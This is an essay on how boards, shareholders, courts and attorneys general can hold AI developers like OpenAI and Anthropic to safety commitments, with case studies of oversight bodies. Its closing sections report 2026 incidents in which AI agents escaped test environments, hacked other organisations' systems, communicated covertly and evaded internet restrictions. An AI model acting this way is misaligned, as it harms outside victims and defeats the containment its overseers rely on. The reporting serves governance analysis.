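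At the offer price of $83, the first figure would be about $22 billion and the second about 24,100 shares. (The widely reported value of $1.5 trillion at that price includes employees' options and restricted shares, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* notes, so it is too high a base for the 2% test.)

The listing therefore made it about 13,000 times cheaper to qualify, so a pension fund or a rich campaigner could now do so easily. But shareholders who sue on a company's behalf must normally have owned stock when the directors made the disputed decision, so a campaigner would have to buy shares before knowing which decision to challenge.

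OpenAI has not listed its shares, so only the 2% threshold applies. At its $852 billion valuation, a 2% stake is worth about $17 billion. Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation each own far more than 2%, but Microsoft has little financial reason to demand more restraint, and the Foundation can simply replace the directors.

### What a court would review

A shareholder who qualifies to sue will still find it hard to win. Directors meet their duty if their decision is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Suppose testers ask for six more weeks with a new model. The board reads their report, questions them for an afternoon and allows one week, because a rival is about to launch. A judge who would have chosen six weeks would still probably rule for the directors. The shareholder would have a better case if the directors had never seen the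 report.

Owning stock does not by itself make a director of a PBC "interested" for this purpose. Even a director with $20 million of shares would normally count as disinterested. Supporters of governing bodies therefore can't rely on stock ownership alone, which is the objection they would most want to raise.

Even if a suit succeeds, the directors might not have to pay damages. Failing to balance the interests properly does not count as disloyalty or bad faith unless the directors had a conflict of interest or the certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. Companies can generally protect directors from paying damages for lesser failings. A court might order the board to reconsider, but the model could already be on sale by then.

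The suit would also concern the public benefit named in the certificate. A broken promise in a charter or safety policy could be evidence that the board neglected that benefit, but would not be a separate ground for suing. Experts told Boston 25 News that Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. A shareholder who thinks the company is too cautious can use the same law to argue that the board gave profit too little weight.

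The public has no equivalent right. Under the Delaware Code, the public benefit provisions give directors no duty to the people who stand to benefit or to those affected by the company's conduct. Outsiders have to rely on other law. For example, a coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers for allegedly building models they knew could cause catastrophic harm (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*).

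### The duty to watch for danger

Delaware directors also have a duty to monitor their company, known as the *Caremark* duty after a 1996 case. They must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious problems to the board. Later rulings made clear that directors also breach the duty if they knowingly ignore warnings from that system.

Courts rarely find a breach, but *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed that such a case can survive a motion to dismiss. It concerned Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Shareholders alleged that the board had no committee on food safety, no regular discussion of it, and no rule requiring managers to report problems. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream. A Delaware judge later allowed a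 similar claim against Boeing's directors to proceed.

An AI developer whose agents can break into other companies' networks could hardly claim that containing them is a minor matter. The 2% and $2 million thresholds cover only suits over the balancing duty, so they probably would not apply, and someone with a single share might be able to sue.

But this duty concerns what directors know and whether they respond, not how cautious they are. OpenAI's SSC and the safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board already provide much of what Blue Bell lacked. If a committee learns that a model has twice escaped from its test environment, orders closer monitoring and lets training continue, its members have probably met the duty, even if a third escape does great damage. They would face more legal risk if they had heard the same news and done nothing.

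Courts have also mostly applied the duty to illegal conduct and are reluctant to punish directors for lawful risks that turned out badly. Breaking into a stranger's network is usually a crime, but releasing a model that criminals might misuse may be legal. Shareholders sue on the company's behalf, so any damages would go to the company, and the owners of the network would have to bring their own case.

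The duty may do more good before anything goes wrong, because it gives the company's lawyers a reason to insist that directors see bad test results and record what they did about them. That would help with the problem Helen Toner complained of, that OpenAI's board did not get the information it needed.

### Elon Musk's lawsuit

A donor usually cannot sue a charity for drifting from its purpose. Elon Musk, who gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, sued in February 2024. He argued that he had given the money for charitable purposes and that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust by using it to build a business. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that he wanted the court to return more than $130 billion to OpenAI's non-profit arm, remove Altman and Brockman, and undo the restructuring.

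OpenAI answered that Musk's gifts came with no promise that it would remain a non-profit, and that he had pushed for a for-profit business himself and tried to control it. Two law professors testified that they saw nothing wrong with the for-profit arm, which had made the non-profit far richer, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

The jury did not have to choose between these accounts because its nine members agreed on 18 May 2026, after about 90 minutes, that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. The cut-off dates ranged from August 2021 to August 2022, depending on the claim (International Business Times, *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*, 2026). The jury found that Musk had known about the conduct as early as 2021.

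The verdict form shows that jurors answered only questions about time limits, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). The trial therefore left open whether OpenAI had broken a promise to its early donors. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, nonetheless told reporters that the jury had found Musk's stories to be "stories, not facts", according to Hürriyet Daily News.

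Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. In late July, International Business Times still reported only that he had vowed to appeal. An appeal by his company xAI had reached the court, but it concerned a separate dispute over trade secrets.

Time limits on lawsuits are a particular problem when an organisation changes gradually. OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019 but left the non-profit in charge, so a donor who sued that year could have shown little harm. By the time the change was obvious, the deadline for suing over much of what led to it had passed. Musk had also given an unusually large amount and could afford a three-week trial. Someone who had given OpenAI $500 could not realistically have brought the same case, and nobody could bring it against Anthropic, because it raised its money from investors.

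### How two attorneys general kept the non-profit in control

An attorney general supervises charities on the public's behalf and can sue one without being a shareholder or donor. The attorneys general of California and Delaware were also in a good position to bargain when OpenAI wanted to restructure.

Investors had pressed OpenAI to restructure. In late 2024 it raised $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the money into debt unless it became a more conventional business without caps on profits (The Conversation, 2026). OpenAI announced a restructuring plan that December. But its non-profit had charitable assets and a charitable purpose, so California and Delaware could have sued to stop the plan. Even a suit that OpenAI eventually won might have delayed the restructuring for years.

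In May 2025 OpenAI dropped its plan to remove the business from the non-profit's control. In October the attorneys general agreed not to oppose a revised plan that kept this control and strengthened safety oversight. Two months later SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment in the company. The attorneys general could demand concessions because OpenAI needed their consent to raise that much money.

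The officials could perhaps have obtained more from OpenAI. When Health Net, a non-profit health plan in California, became a for-profit insurer in 1992, regulators made it give 80% of its equity to a separate charitable foundation. The OpenAI Foundation received 26%. A scholar of non-profit accountability makes this comparison in The Conversation and thinks the officials let OpenAI abandon its commitment to safety. But the difference in control is smaller than the equity figures suggest, because the OpenAI Foundation can appoint the whole board.

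Attorneys general also decide when to act. California's attorney general declined to join Musk's suit in 2025. On 16 November 2026 he sued OpenAI, alleging that it had failed to contain experimental AI systems adequately. OpenAI disputes this, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*, which also reports the suit. A later attorney general might be more lenient. In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, Jesse Fried told Gioino (2026) that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked to modify the 2025 agreement because the company's structure made it hard to list at a good price.

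### How OpenAI lost the word "safely"

American charities describe their mission each year in a public tax form. In its forms for 2022 and 2023, OpenAI said it wanted to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In its form for 2024, filed in late 2025, OpenAI said only that its mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, compared the forms year by year and found that OpenAI had deleted almost the entire earlier statement. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, counted this as one of six changes in nine years.

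The 2018 Charter had already stated the mission in nearly the same words as the new sentence, but it also makes several safety commitments that the tax form does not.

It is not publicly known who at OpenAI approved removing "safely" from its mission statement. Tax authorities do not have to approve a charity's mission statement before it files the form. The Conversation adds that the agreement with California does not show whether the attorney general knew the word had been removed.

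Fried thinks the deletion is "not that consequential", because the attorneys general still require the Foundation to focus on safety and the Foundation can still veto decisions. The Conversation article argues that it will be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety if neither organisation's mission mentions it. Fried is probably right about the most dangerous models, since the safety committee's powers do not depend on the mission's wording. The wording could matter more in a close case, because the directors can consider only the mission when they decide a safety question, and "benefits all of humanity" makes it easier to argue that a useful model should come out quickly.

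The approval and notice rules in the 2025 agreement would make it harder for the for-profit company to change its mission again.

### How Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, links a model's abilities to the precautions the company must take. The policy originally committed Anthropic to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause on those grounds if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

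A reasonable argument for the change is that a company without a lead cannot delay the frontier by stopping alone. But the original pledge was useful because it did not depend on what rivals did. Anthropic now has to judge how dangerous its model is and how large its lead is, and it has a financial interest in both answers.

Under earlier versions of the policy, the board approved changes in consultation with the LTBT. If Anthropic followed this procedure, the directors approved the new version, and the trustees could advise against it but not block it. The trustees could have responded by replacing directors, though this is harder than their nominal majority suggests. Boston 25 News reports that the trust directly elects only three of the seven directors under the structure in the prospectus. It nominates a fourth, but a board committee that the founders are expected to control must consent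 to that person's appointment or removal.

On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times. This is broader than the pledge the company dropped in February, but it includes no test that would trigger a delay. Investors can sue a listed company for misleading them, although courts often treat such general assurances as too vague to support a case. Investors would also have to show that they lost money, but breaking a promise to be careful might well raise the share price.

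Critics can still damage a company's reputation. The National's *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (2026) reports that about 80 researchers, executives and academics called Anthropic reckless in a public statement the day before the listing. But the shares ended their first day 17% above the offer price, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Customers or employees may care more than investors did, but they can only leave or protest, not make the company keep its commitments.

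### Which commitments had an enforcer

OpenAI's commitments were enforceable when it made them to someone who could penalize it for breaking them. Its 2024 investors could have converted $6.6 billion into debt, and California can sue the company over the 2025 agreement. Shareholders can enforce directors' duties to inform themselves and to monitor serious risks, but those duties rarely require a particular decision. Nobody outside the companies had comparable power to hold OpenAI to its promise to assist a rival or its use of the word "safely", or to hold Anthropic to its pledge to pause.

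A developer that pledges to pause could make the pledge harder to drop by writing it into its certificate of incorporation, which directors cannot amend without a shareholder vote. At Anthropic that would not be enough, because the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters, so the certificate would also have to give the trust a separate vote on any change to the pledge. If the trustees then refused to release the company from the pledge, it might have to pause under a rule written years earlier for different models, even when pausing did little good.

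## What happened when such bodies defied investors and staff

Voting rights and written rules matter little if the people who lose out under them can force a company to back down. For example, OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 but took him back within five days. In 2021, the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's tried to stop sales of its ice cream in territory that Israel controls, and lost a longer fight with the company's owner, Unilever. Two newspaper groups had bodies with similar but narrower powers. At Google, DeepMind never became independent as planned, and an ethics council lasted nine days.

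### The complaint against Altman

OpenAI's board had six members in November 2023: Altman; Greg Brockman, the president, who chaired it; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three outsiders, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. The board fully controlled the for-profit business and had no duty to make money for its investors. Fried and Reiter recount that OpenAI had advised those investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

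The complaint began with Sutskever. At the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, he testified that he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year and had discussed it "for a long time" with Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), the board asked him to write up his evidence, and he produced a 52-page document. He accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another.

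Other witnesses gave similar accounts. Toner testified that there was no single cause for Altman's firing and described a pattern concerning his honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026). McCauley said the directors doubted they could trust what he told them and had been through "repeated crisis events" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). In recorded testimony, Murati complained that Altman would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026).

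Altman testified that he was honest and trustworthy. His accusers all had reasons to think badly of him or to justify themselves, since Toner and McCauley had lost their board seats and Sutskever and Murati had started competing companies. Their accounts were consistent with each other, but the jury ruled only that Musk had sued too late and did not decide whether the accounts were true.

### Five days in November

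At noon on Friday 17 November, Altman joined a video call with every director except Brockman and learned that he had lost his job and his board seat. The board made Murati interim chief executive and announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. Brockman resigned in protest. Microsoft, which held 49% of the for-profit business and had committed up to $13 billion, heard the news minutes before the public did. That day it said it remained committed to OpenAI and its new leader.

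By Saturday, Microsoft was privately pressing for Altman's return, as were other investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital. OpenAI's senior managers were negotiating with the board on his behalf. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that they could not have a duty to let the company die. One director replied that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". This was probably correct in law, because the directors were responsible for the non-profit's purpose rather than the survival of the business, but it was unlikely to persuade 770 employees.

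McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to tell them there had been an "evil coup".

On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. The four remaining directors told staff that dismissing Altman was the only way to defend OpenAI's mission. Microsoft responded by announcing that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there, and it was prepared to hire their colleagues too. At some point in the crisis, the directors met with Anthropic to discuss a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever testified that he was "not excited" by the idea.

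On Monday about 700 of the 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. The signers included Murati and Sutskever. Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier and now publicly regretted it. He later testified that he had changed sides to keep the company from being destroyed.

The board gave in and announced on 22 November that Altman would return as chief executive. All the directors except D'Angelo left, two new ones joined him, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings. A speaker quoted in ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* said Microsoft was instrumental in both Altman's return and the choice of the new board.

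The employees had money at stake as well as jobs. Many were about to sell shares to investors led by Thrive, at nearly three times the price from earlier that year. Shares worth $3 million at the new price would have been worth about $1.1 million at the old one, and perhaps nothing if the company collapsed. Carrying out their threat would have reduced the value of the employees' own shares, which might have made the threat hard to believe, but Microsoft's offer of jobs made it much more credible.

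Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI's staff had any legal power over the board. Altman pointed out in court that the outgoing directors had dismissed him, rehired him and appointed their own successors, according to California Insider. He had said on an earlier podcast that the board could legally fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called its own kind of governance failure.

OpenAI's mission probably suffered, at least as the old directors understood it. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety there, testified that the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience. She left after OpenAI dissolved her team, which studied the risks of advanced AI, and said the mission would be hard to achieve without such work. OpenAI also disbanded the team working to keep very capable AI under human control. Jan Leike, who had helped lead that team, resigned in May 2024, complaining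 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as TIME reported. Sutskever and Murati left the same year. Campbell also said that OpenAI had been turning from research towards products while she was there, so some of this might have happened even if the board had never acted.

### Was it a test of safety oversight?

OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal. Fortune (2024) reported that the firm examined 30,000 documents and found that the old board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down. According to OpenAI's published summary, the decision was not prompted by concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or the company's finances. The firm found no wrongdoing that would have required Altman's removal, and he rejoined the board in March 2024, as The Japan Times (2024) reported. It also concluded that the old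 board's public statement accurately described its reasons.

If WilmerHale was right, the board did not try to stop a dangerous model in November 2023. We therefore can't infer from the episode how employees would respond to a board that presented evidence that a particular model needed six more weeks of testing. WilmerHale's finding also undermines two popular accounts, one in which greed defeated a safety campaign and another in which safety campaigners nearly wrecked a successful company.

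But the review does not separate trust from safety as clearly as OpenAI's summary suggests. A board learns about most dangers from the chief executive, so it can't oversee safety if it can't believe him. When the board dismissed Altman, it said his lack of candour had hindered it in carrying out its responsibilities.

An allegation at the trial shows how concerns about honesty and safety can overlap. Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. David Schizer, the law professor who testified for Musk, said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model later proved safe. The court never established whether the allegation was true. If it was, a director who objected could truthfully have said he was concerned about dishonesty rather than the product's safety.

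Some of Altman's critics also seem to have worried about where his leadership would take AI. According to reporting by the journalist Karen Hao, cited in Fortune (2025), Murati told staff in 2023 that she was not comfortable with Altman leading them to AGI, and Sutskever said Altman should not have his "finger on the button". Fried and Reiter cite press reports that Altman had clashed with Toner over a research paper in which she criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's. They accept that the directors' real motives may have been different.

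The 2023 crisis is therefore better evidence about a board's power to remove a chief executive than about its power to stop a model. Delaying one model leaves the leadership in place, but employees whose popular chief executive is dismissed must accept a new leader and perhaps a new direction. Nobody asked employees to accept a delay in 2023, though they might have resisted a long one too, particularly just before a share sale.

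### Ben & Jerry's and Unilever

When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an eleven-member board that it would not control. Its nine independent directors chose their own successors, and only they could remove one another. The board was primarily responsible for the company's social mission, and it could block any use of the trademark that it reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand's integrity. Unilever kept all other powers, including the power to appoint the chief executive, who ran the business and employed the staff.

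The arrangement had some success. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. The independent directors say they objected on behalf of the social mission and Unilever agreed to keep the factory open. On other occasions, they privately considered suing Unilever.

The public dispute concerned Avi Zinger, who had held the licence to make and sell Ben & Jerry's ice cream in Israel since the late 1980s. In July 2020 the Ben & Jerry's board told managers to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements in the occupied territories. Zinger kept selling there, apparently because Israeli law forbids companies to refuse customers based on where they live, so Ben & Jerry's could hardly leave the settlements without leaving Israel.

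On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that sales in the territories conflicted with its values and that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive, whose staff ran the website, added a promise to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The board had the right to protect the brand, but its independent directors had not agreed to this promise, so they told NBC that the announcement did not reflect their position.

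Unilever soon faced criticism from American politicians, lawsuits and a campaign by an activist investor. Several American states sold nearly $1 billion of their pension funds' holdings in the company. The financial damage is hard to measure. Fried and Reiter put the immediate fall in Unilever's market value at almost $10 billion, but the company also published disappointing results that week. Gioino, reporting on an interview with Fried, put the fall over the following months at $20 billion to $26 billion. The states' sales were less than 1% of the company's value of about $150 billion, so they can't explain much of either fall by themselves. Unilever's chief executive announced his retirement in 2022, but he had also presided over a failed takeover bid.

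In June 2022, six months before Zinger's licence was due to expire, Unilever settled his lawsuit. The settlement made him the owner of the business in Israel and the territories, with permanent rights to run it under the brand's Hebrew and Arabic names. The independent directors, who had tried to end his licence, sued Unilever in July, alleging that it had broken the 2000 agreement.

The independent directors did win concessions in a settlement that December. Under its terms, as amended the next year, Unilever promised to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on almonds from Palestinian farmers, and to make two payments of $2.5 million to human rights groups chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, with Unilever's consent. These commitments totaled at least $25 million. But Unilever rejected the first groups Mittal chose, and an arbitrator found the refusal reasonable. The directors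 sued again in November 2024, claiming among other things that Unilever had not paid for the almonds and had blocked their public statements about Israel. Unilever denied the claims.

In June 2025 Unilever stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which had received about $5 million a year, saying the trustees were resisting an audit. It also dismissed Ben & Jerry's chief executive. Co-founder Jerry Greenfield quit during the public dispute, according to Gioino.

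Unilever finished separating its ice cream business in December 2025, and the new owner, The Magnum Ice Cream Company, acted faster than Unilever had. It changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, counting years already served, which disqualified Mittal and two colleagues. The others resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. By late January 2026 only Magnum's two appointees remained on the board. Magnum reportedly planned to appoint a new independent chair, who would then choose other independent directors. The former directors asked a court to let them challenge the changes, so Magnum may yet prove to have had no right to make them.

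Fried and Reiter also argue that the directors exceeded their mandate. The social mission written down in 2000 covered issues such as sustainable farming, fair trade and opposition to growth hormones in milk, and the company's articles called it "nonpartisan". The directors would reply that the same articles refer to eliminating injustice in "international communities". But when a body moves beyond its best-known purposes, opponents can more easily accuse it of breaking the agreement.

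### The Times and The Wall Street Journal

Fried and Reiter say that before OpenAI and Anthropic, only Ben & Jerry's had tried giving mission guardians power over investors. They do not discuss newspapers, where something similar began almost two decades earlier.

Rupert Murdoch bought The Times and The Sunday Times in 1981. The British government approved the purchase without a full competition inquiry, on legally binding conditions. One was that he could not appoint or dismiss either paper's editor without the approval of a majority of the company's independent national directors.

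A year later Murdoch wanted to replace Harold Evans, the editor of The Times. He pressed Evans to resign instead of asking the directors to dismiss him. Evans resigned after holding out for about a week, so the directors never had to vote. Although they had the power to keep Evans in his post, they could not have made Murdoch give him a budget or work with him.

In 2013 the directors withheld approval of the company's new editors for both papers because they feared the company was preparing to merge the titles. The two men worked as "acting" editors for about eight months, until the directors approved them. In 2022 the government released the company from the 1981 conditions.

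Murdoch accepted a similar arrangement in 2007, when his company, News Corporation, bought Dow Jones, the publisher of *The Wall Street Journal*, for about $5 billion. The Bancroft family, who controlled Dow Jones, worried about the newspaper's independence, so the sale agreement created a special committee of five outsiders. The company needed the committee's approval to hire or dismiss the Journal's top editors. In April 2008, about four months after the purchase closed, the managing editor, Marcus Brauchli, resigned under pressure. The committee complained that it had learned of the decision only after it was made, but did not reverse it. The committee then approved the company's choice of successor, Robert Thomson, a former editor of *The Times*.

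Fried and Reiter's claim covers only missions sharply at odds with profit, so whether these cases contradict it depends on how strictly one reads it. An independent newspaper may sell better than one that follows its owner's orders, so mission and profit conflicted less at these companies than at OpenAI. But the outsiders at both companies could legally overrule the owner to protect a purpose other than profit, and their powers were narrow in much the same way as those of Ben & Jerry's directors. The cases are therefore probably still relevant to whether such bodies work.

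Including the two newspaper bodies changes the conclusion, because neither did its owner serious financial harm and both were too weak to protect an editor the owner wanted to remove. These cases support the usual criticism that guardians do too little more than Fried and Reiter's fear that they do too much.

### Two bodies at Google that never gained power

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014. DeepMind's founders then spent years seeking more independence. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that they had proposed, among other ideas, a legal structure used by non-profit groups, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google refused, and that spring DeepMind's leaders told staff the talks were over. By then the laboratory relied on Google for money and computing power, so the founders had little bargaining power. They might have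 done better to insist on the structure in 2014, when Google still needed their agreement to the sale.

Google announced an eight-member outside council on AI ethics on 26 March 2019. The council could only give advice and was due to meet four times that year. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Another member withdrew. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met.

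Google's council never defied anyone, so its end offers little evidence about whether oversight bodies can resist investors. But it shows that employees can bring down such a body just because they object to its members, even without having a large stake in the decision. Google could also abolish the council whenever it became an embarrassment, because no contract or government condition protected it.

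### Why the bodies lost

The table compares the four cases in which a body had real power.

| | OpenAI, 2023 | Ben & Jerry's, from 2021 | The Times, 1982 | Dow Jones, 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Power held** | Full control of the business | Protection of the social mission and the brand | Approval of editors' appointment and dismissal | Approval of top editors' appointment and dismissal |
| **Reason given** | The chief executive was not candid | Sales in the territories conflicted with company values | None, as the directors never voted | The company told the committee too late |
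| **Who resisted** | Staff, Microsoft and other investors | Unilever, and later Magnum | Murdoch | News Corporation |
| **Means** | A threat to leave, with jobs waiting at Microsoft | Sale of local rights, cuts in funding, new bylaws | Pressure on the editor to resign | Pressure on the editor to resign |
| **Outcome for the mission** | Altman returned and most of the board left | Sales continued permanently | The editor left | The editor left |

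Weak powers explain the newspaper cases well. A body's right to approve dismissals does not help an editor if the owner can make the job unbearable. Weak powers also explain part of what happened at Ben & Jerry's, where the directors had a say over the brand but Unilever controlled the staff, the money and the lawsuit with Zinger. They explain almost nothing about what happened at OpenAI, where the directors had all the legal power they needed.

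OpenAI's directors prepared badly. WilmerHale found that they had not expected their decision to destabilise the company. They had 52 pages of evidence but gave the public only a brief statement. They gave Microsoft, the company's largest investor, a few minutes' notice, and chose an interim chief executive who had turned against them by Monday. Sutskever testified that he avoided the internet for most of that weekend and did not at first know about Microsoft's plan to hire the staff. Secrecy beforehand was reasonable, since Altman could have organised his supporters. But the directors could have secured a willing successor and had examples of Altman's conduct ready to show employees on Friday afternoon.

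A better explanation from the board might not have won over the staff. Murati and Sutskever probably knew the complaints against Altman better than almost any other employee, yet both signed the letter demanding his return.

The share sale gave employees a strong reason to want Altman back, but it is hard to tell how much it mattered. Sutskever voted for the dismissal even though his own stake was a large fortune. It was worth about $7 billion by the time he testified, though presumably much less in 2023. Someone with no shares could also have had good reason to sign. An employee might have thought the board was probably right but expected nine in ten of her colleagues to leave for Microsoft. The remaining company could then do little for its mission, so signing would look like the best way to save it. Sutskever gave a similar reason.

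Employees' shares cannot explain the other defeats either, because the resistance at Ben & Jerry's and the newspapers came from the owners rather than from a staff revolt.

Fried and Reiter think the idea of guardians is itself flawed. They doubt that either crisis would have happened under ordinary directors, who answer to people with money at risk. This is plausible for Ben & Jerry's, because a board appointed by Unilever would hardly have picked that fight. But such a board might not have saved the Waterbury factory either. Open conflicts make the news more often than plans an owner quietly drops, so a list of famous cases will make guardians look more destructive than they are. Gioino reports stronger evidence against guardians, which is that neither Sutskever nor Murati installed them when starting their own companies. Both had seen the arrangement fail from inside, though founders also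 have an interest in keeping control.

The bodies all depended on something their opponents controlled, though no single explanation covers every case. OpenAI's board could not replace 700 researchers and engineers or Microsoft's computers. Ben & Jerry's directors could not run an ice cream business without Unilever, and the newspapers' outsiders could not run a newsroom. Legal power was most useful when a body could use it without much help from its opponents.

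The directors of The Times came closest to this in 2013. They only had to withhold their approval, and both papers kept publishing in the meantime. A safety committee that refuses to approve a model is in a similar position, because it does not need a new chief executive or the staff's enthusiasm. But the delay at The Times cost its owner almost nothing, while delaying an AI developer's best model could cost billions of dollars.

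## What the bodies did during the pauses and incidents of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some of their own work in 2026, and OpenAI held back a new model it had planned to release. Mission guardians exist to bring about decisions like these, but it is unclear whether they played any part in these ones.

The pauses followed incidents in which AI agents left the environments meant to contain them during tests and broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations and found three such incidents, later four, according to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026).

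### What stopped and who announced it

After the attack, OpenAI first paused work in its research clusters wherever a frontier model could run code or use tools that reached the internet. It then let the work resume one project at a time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. This pause covered the latest models that OpenAI intended to release. The company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer.

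OpenAI's second reason to stop was its new model, Astra. On 6 August the company concluded that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The next day OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing all internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. On 1 September its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the "critical" rating. By then the company had restarted its largest run but was still holding back some smaller experiments.

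Later that month OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models after an agent in a training run got past a restriction on internet access, the Press Trust of India reported. A few days later OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and for telling users accurately what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

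In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

| Company | Date | What stopped | How long | Who announced it | Known part of a governing body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | After the July attack | Research work in which frontier models could run code or reach the internet | Resumed in stages | OpenAI, 18 August | None mentioned |
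| OpenAI | After the July attack | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | OpenAI, 18 August | None mentioned |
| OpenAI | Before 18 August | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | OpenAI, 18 August | None mentioned |
| OpenAI | 7 August | Astra work that fell short of new security rules | Until each project met the rules, with many still paused on 18 August | OpenAI, 7 August | None mentioned |
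| Anthropic | By 31 August | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | Anthropic, 31 August | Unclear |
| OpenAI | By 25 September | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | End date unclear | OpenAI | Unclear |
| OpenAI | 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Not released | Saachi Jain | None mentioned |

OpenAI said in September that it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. It had probably resumed by mid-November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that by then OpenAI had a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and had agreed to let METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, study its largest reinforcement learning run. Neither fact proves that training had resumed, because OpenAI may have trained most of GPT-6.2 before the pause, and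 METR could study a finished run. It is also unclear who judged the new safeguards good enough.

### The two delays that the safety committee requested

The best evidence that a governing body changed a decision comes from before these stops. In May 2026 Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee (the SSC), testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested" that OpenAI delay a model. He said its questions, or its requests for more data before a final review, had caused delays on many other occasions. According to Not For Private Gain, he added that nobody had pushed back.

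Kolter was under oath, and his account shows that the committee does more than receive reports. But he has an interest in the committee looking effective, and he did not say which models it delayed, when, or for how long. The committee existed for about a year before the 2025 agreement strengthened its powers, so both requests may date from then.

The lack of resistance is hard to interpret. Managers may have accepted the committee's authority, or the delays may have been too short to be worth contesting. If a model were due out on a Tuesday and the committee wanted test results that would arrive on Friday, a chief executive who wanted good relations with the committee would wait. We would learn more from how managers responded to a request that cost the company two months of sales.

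Both requests also concerned releases, but the July attack came from an internal test. So far there is no public example of the SSC stopping a test or a training run.

### What the committee could have known before the attack

OpenAI's staff saw the first signs of trouble in May, about two months before the attack on Hugging Face, when they noticed that agents meant to work separately were communicating with one another. They did not understand what this meant. On 27 June, staff responding to suspicious activity traced it to a cyber evaluation and advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". A week later agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, days before the attack.

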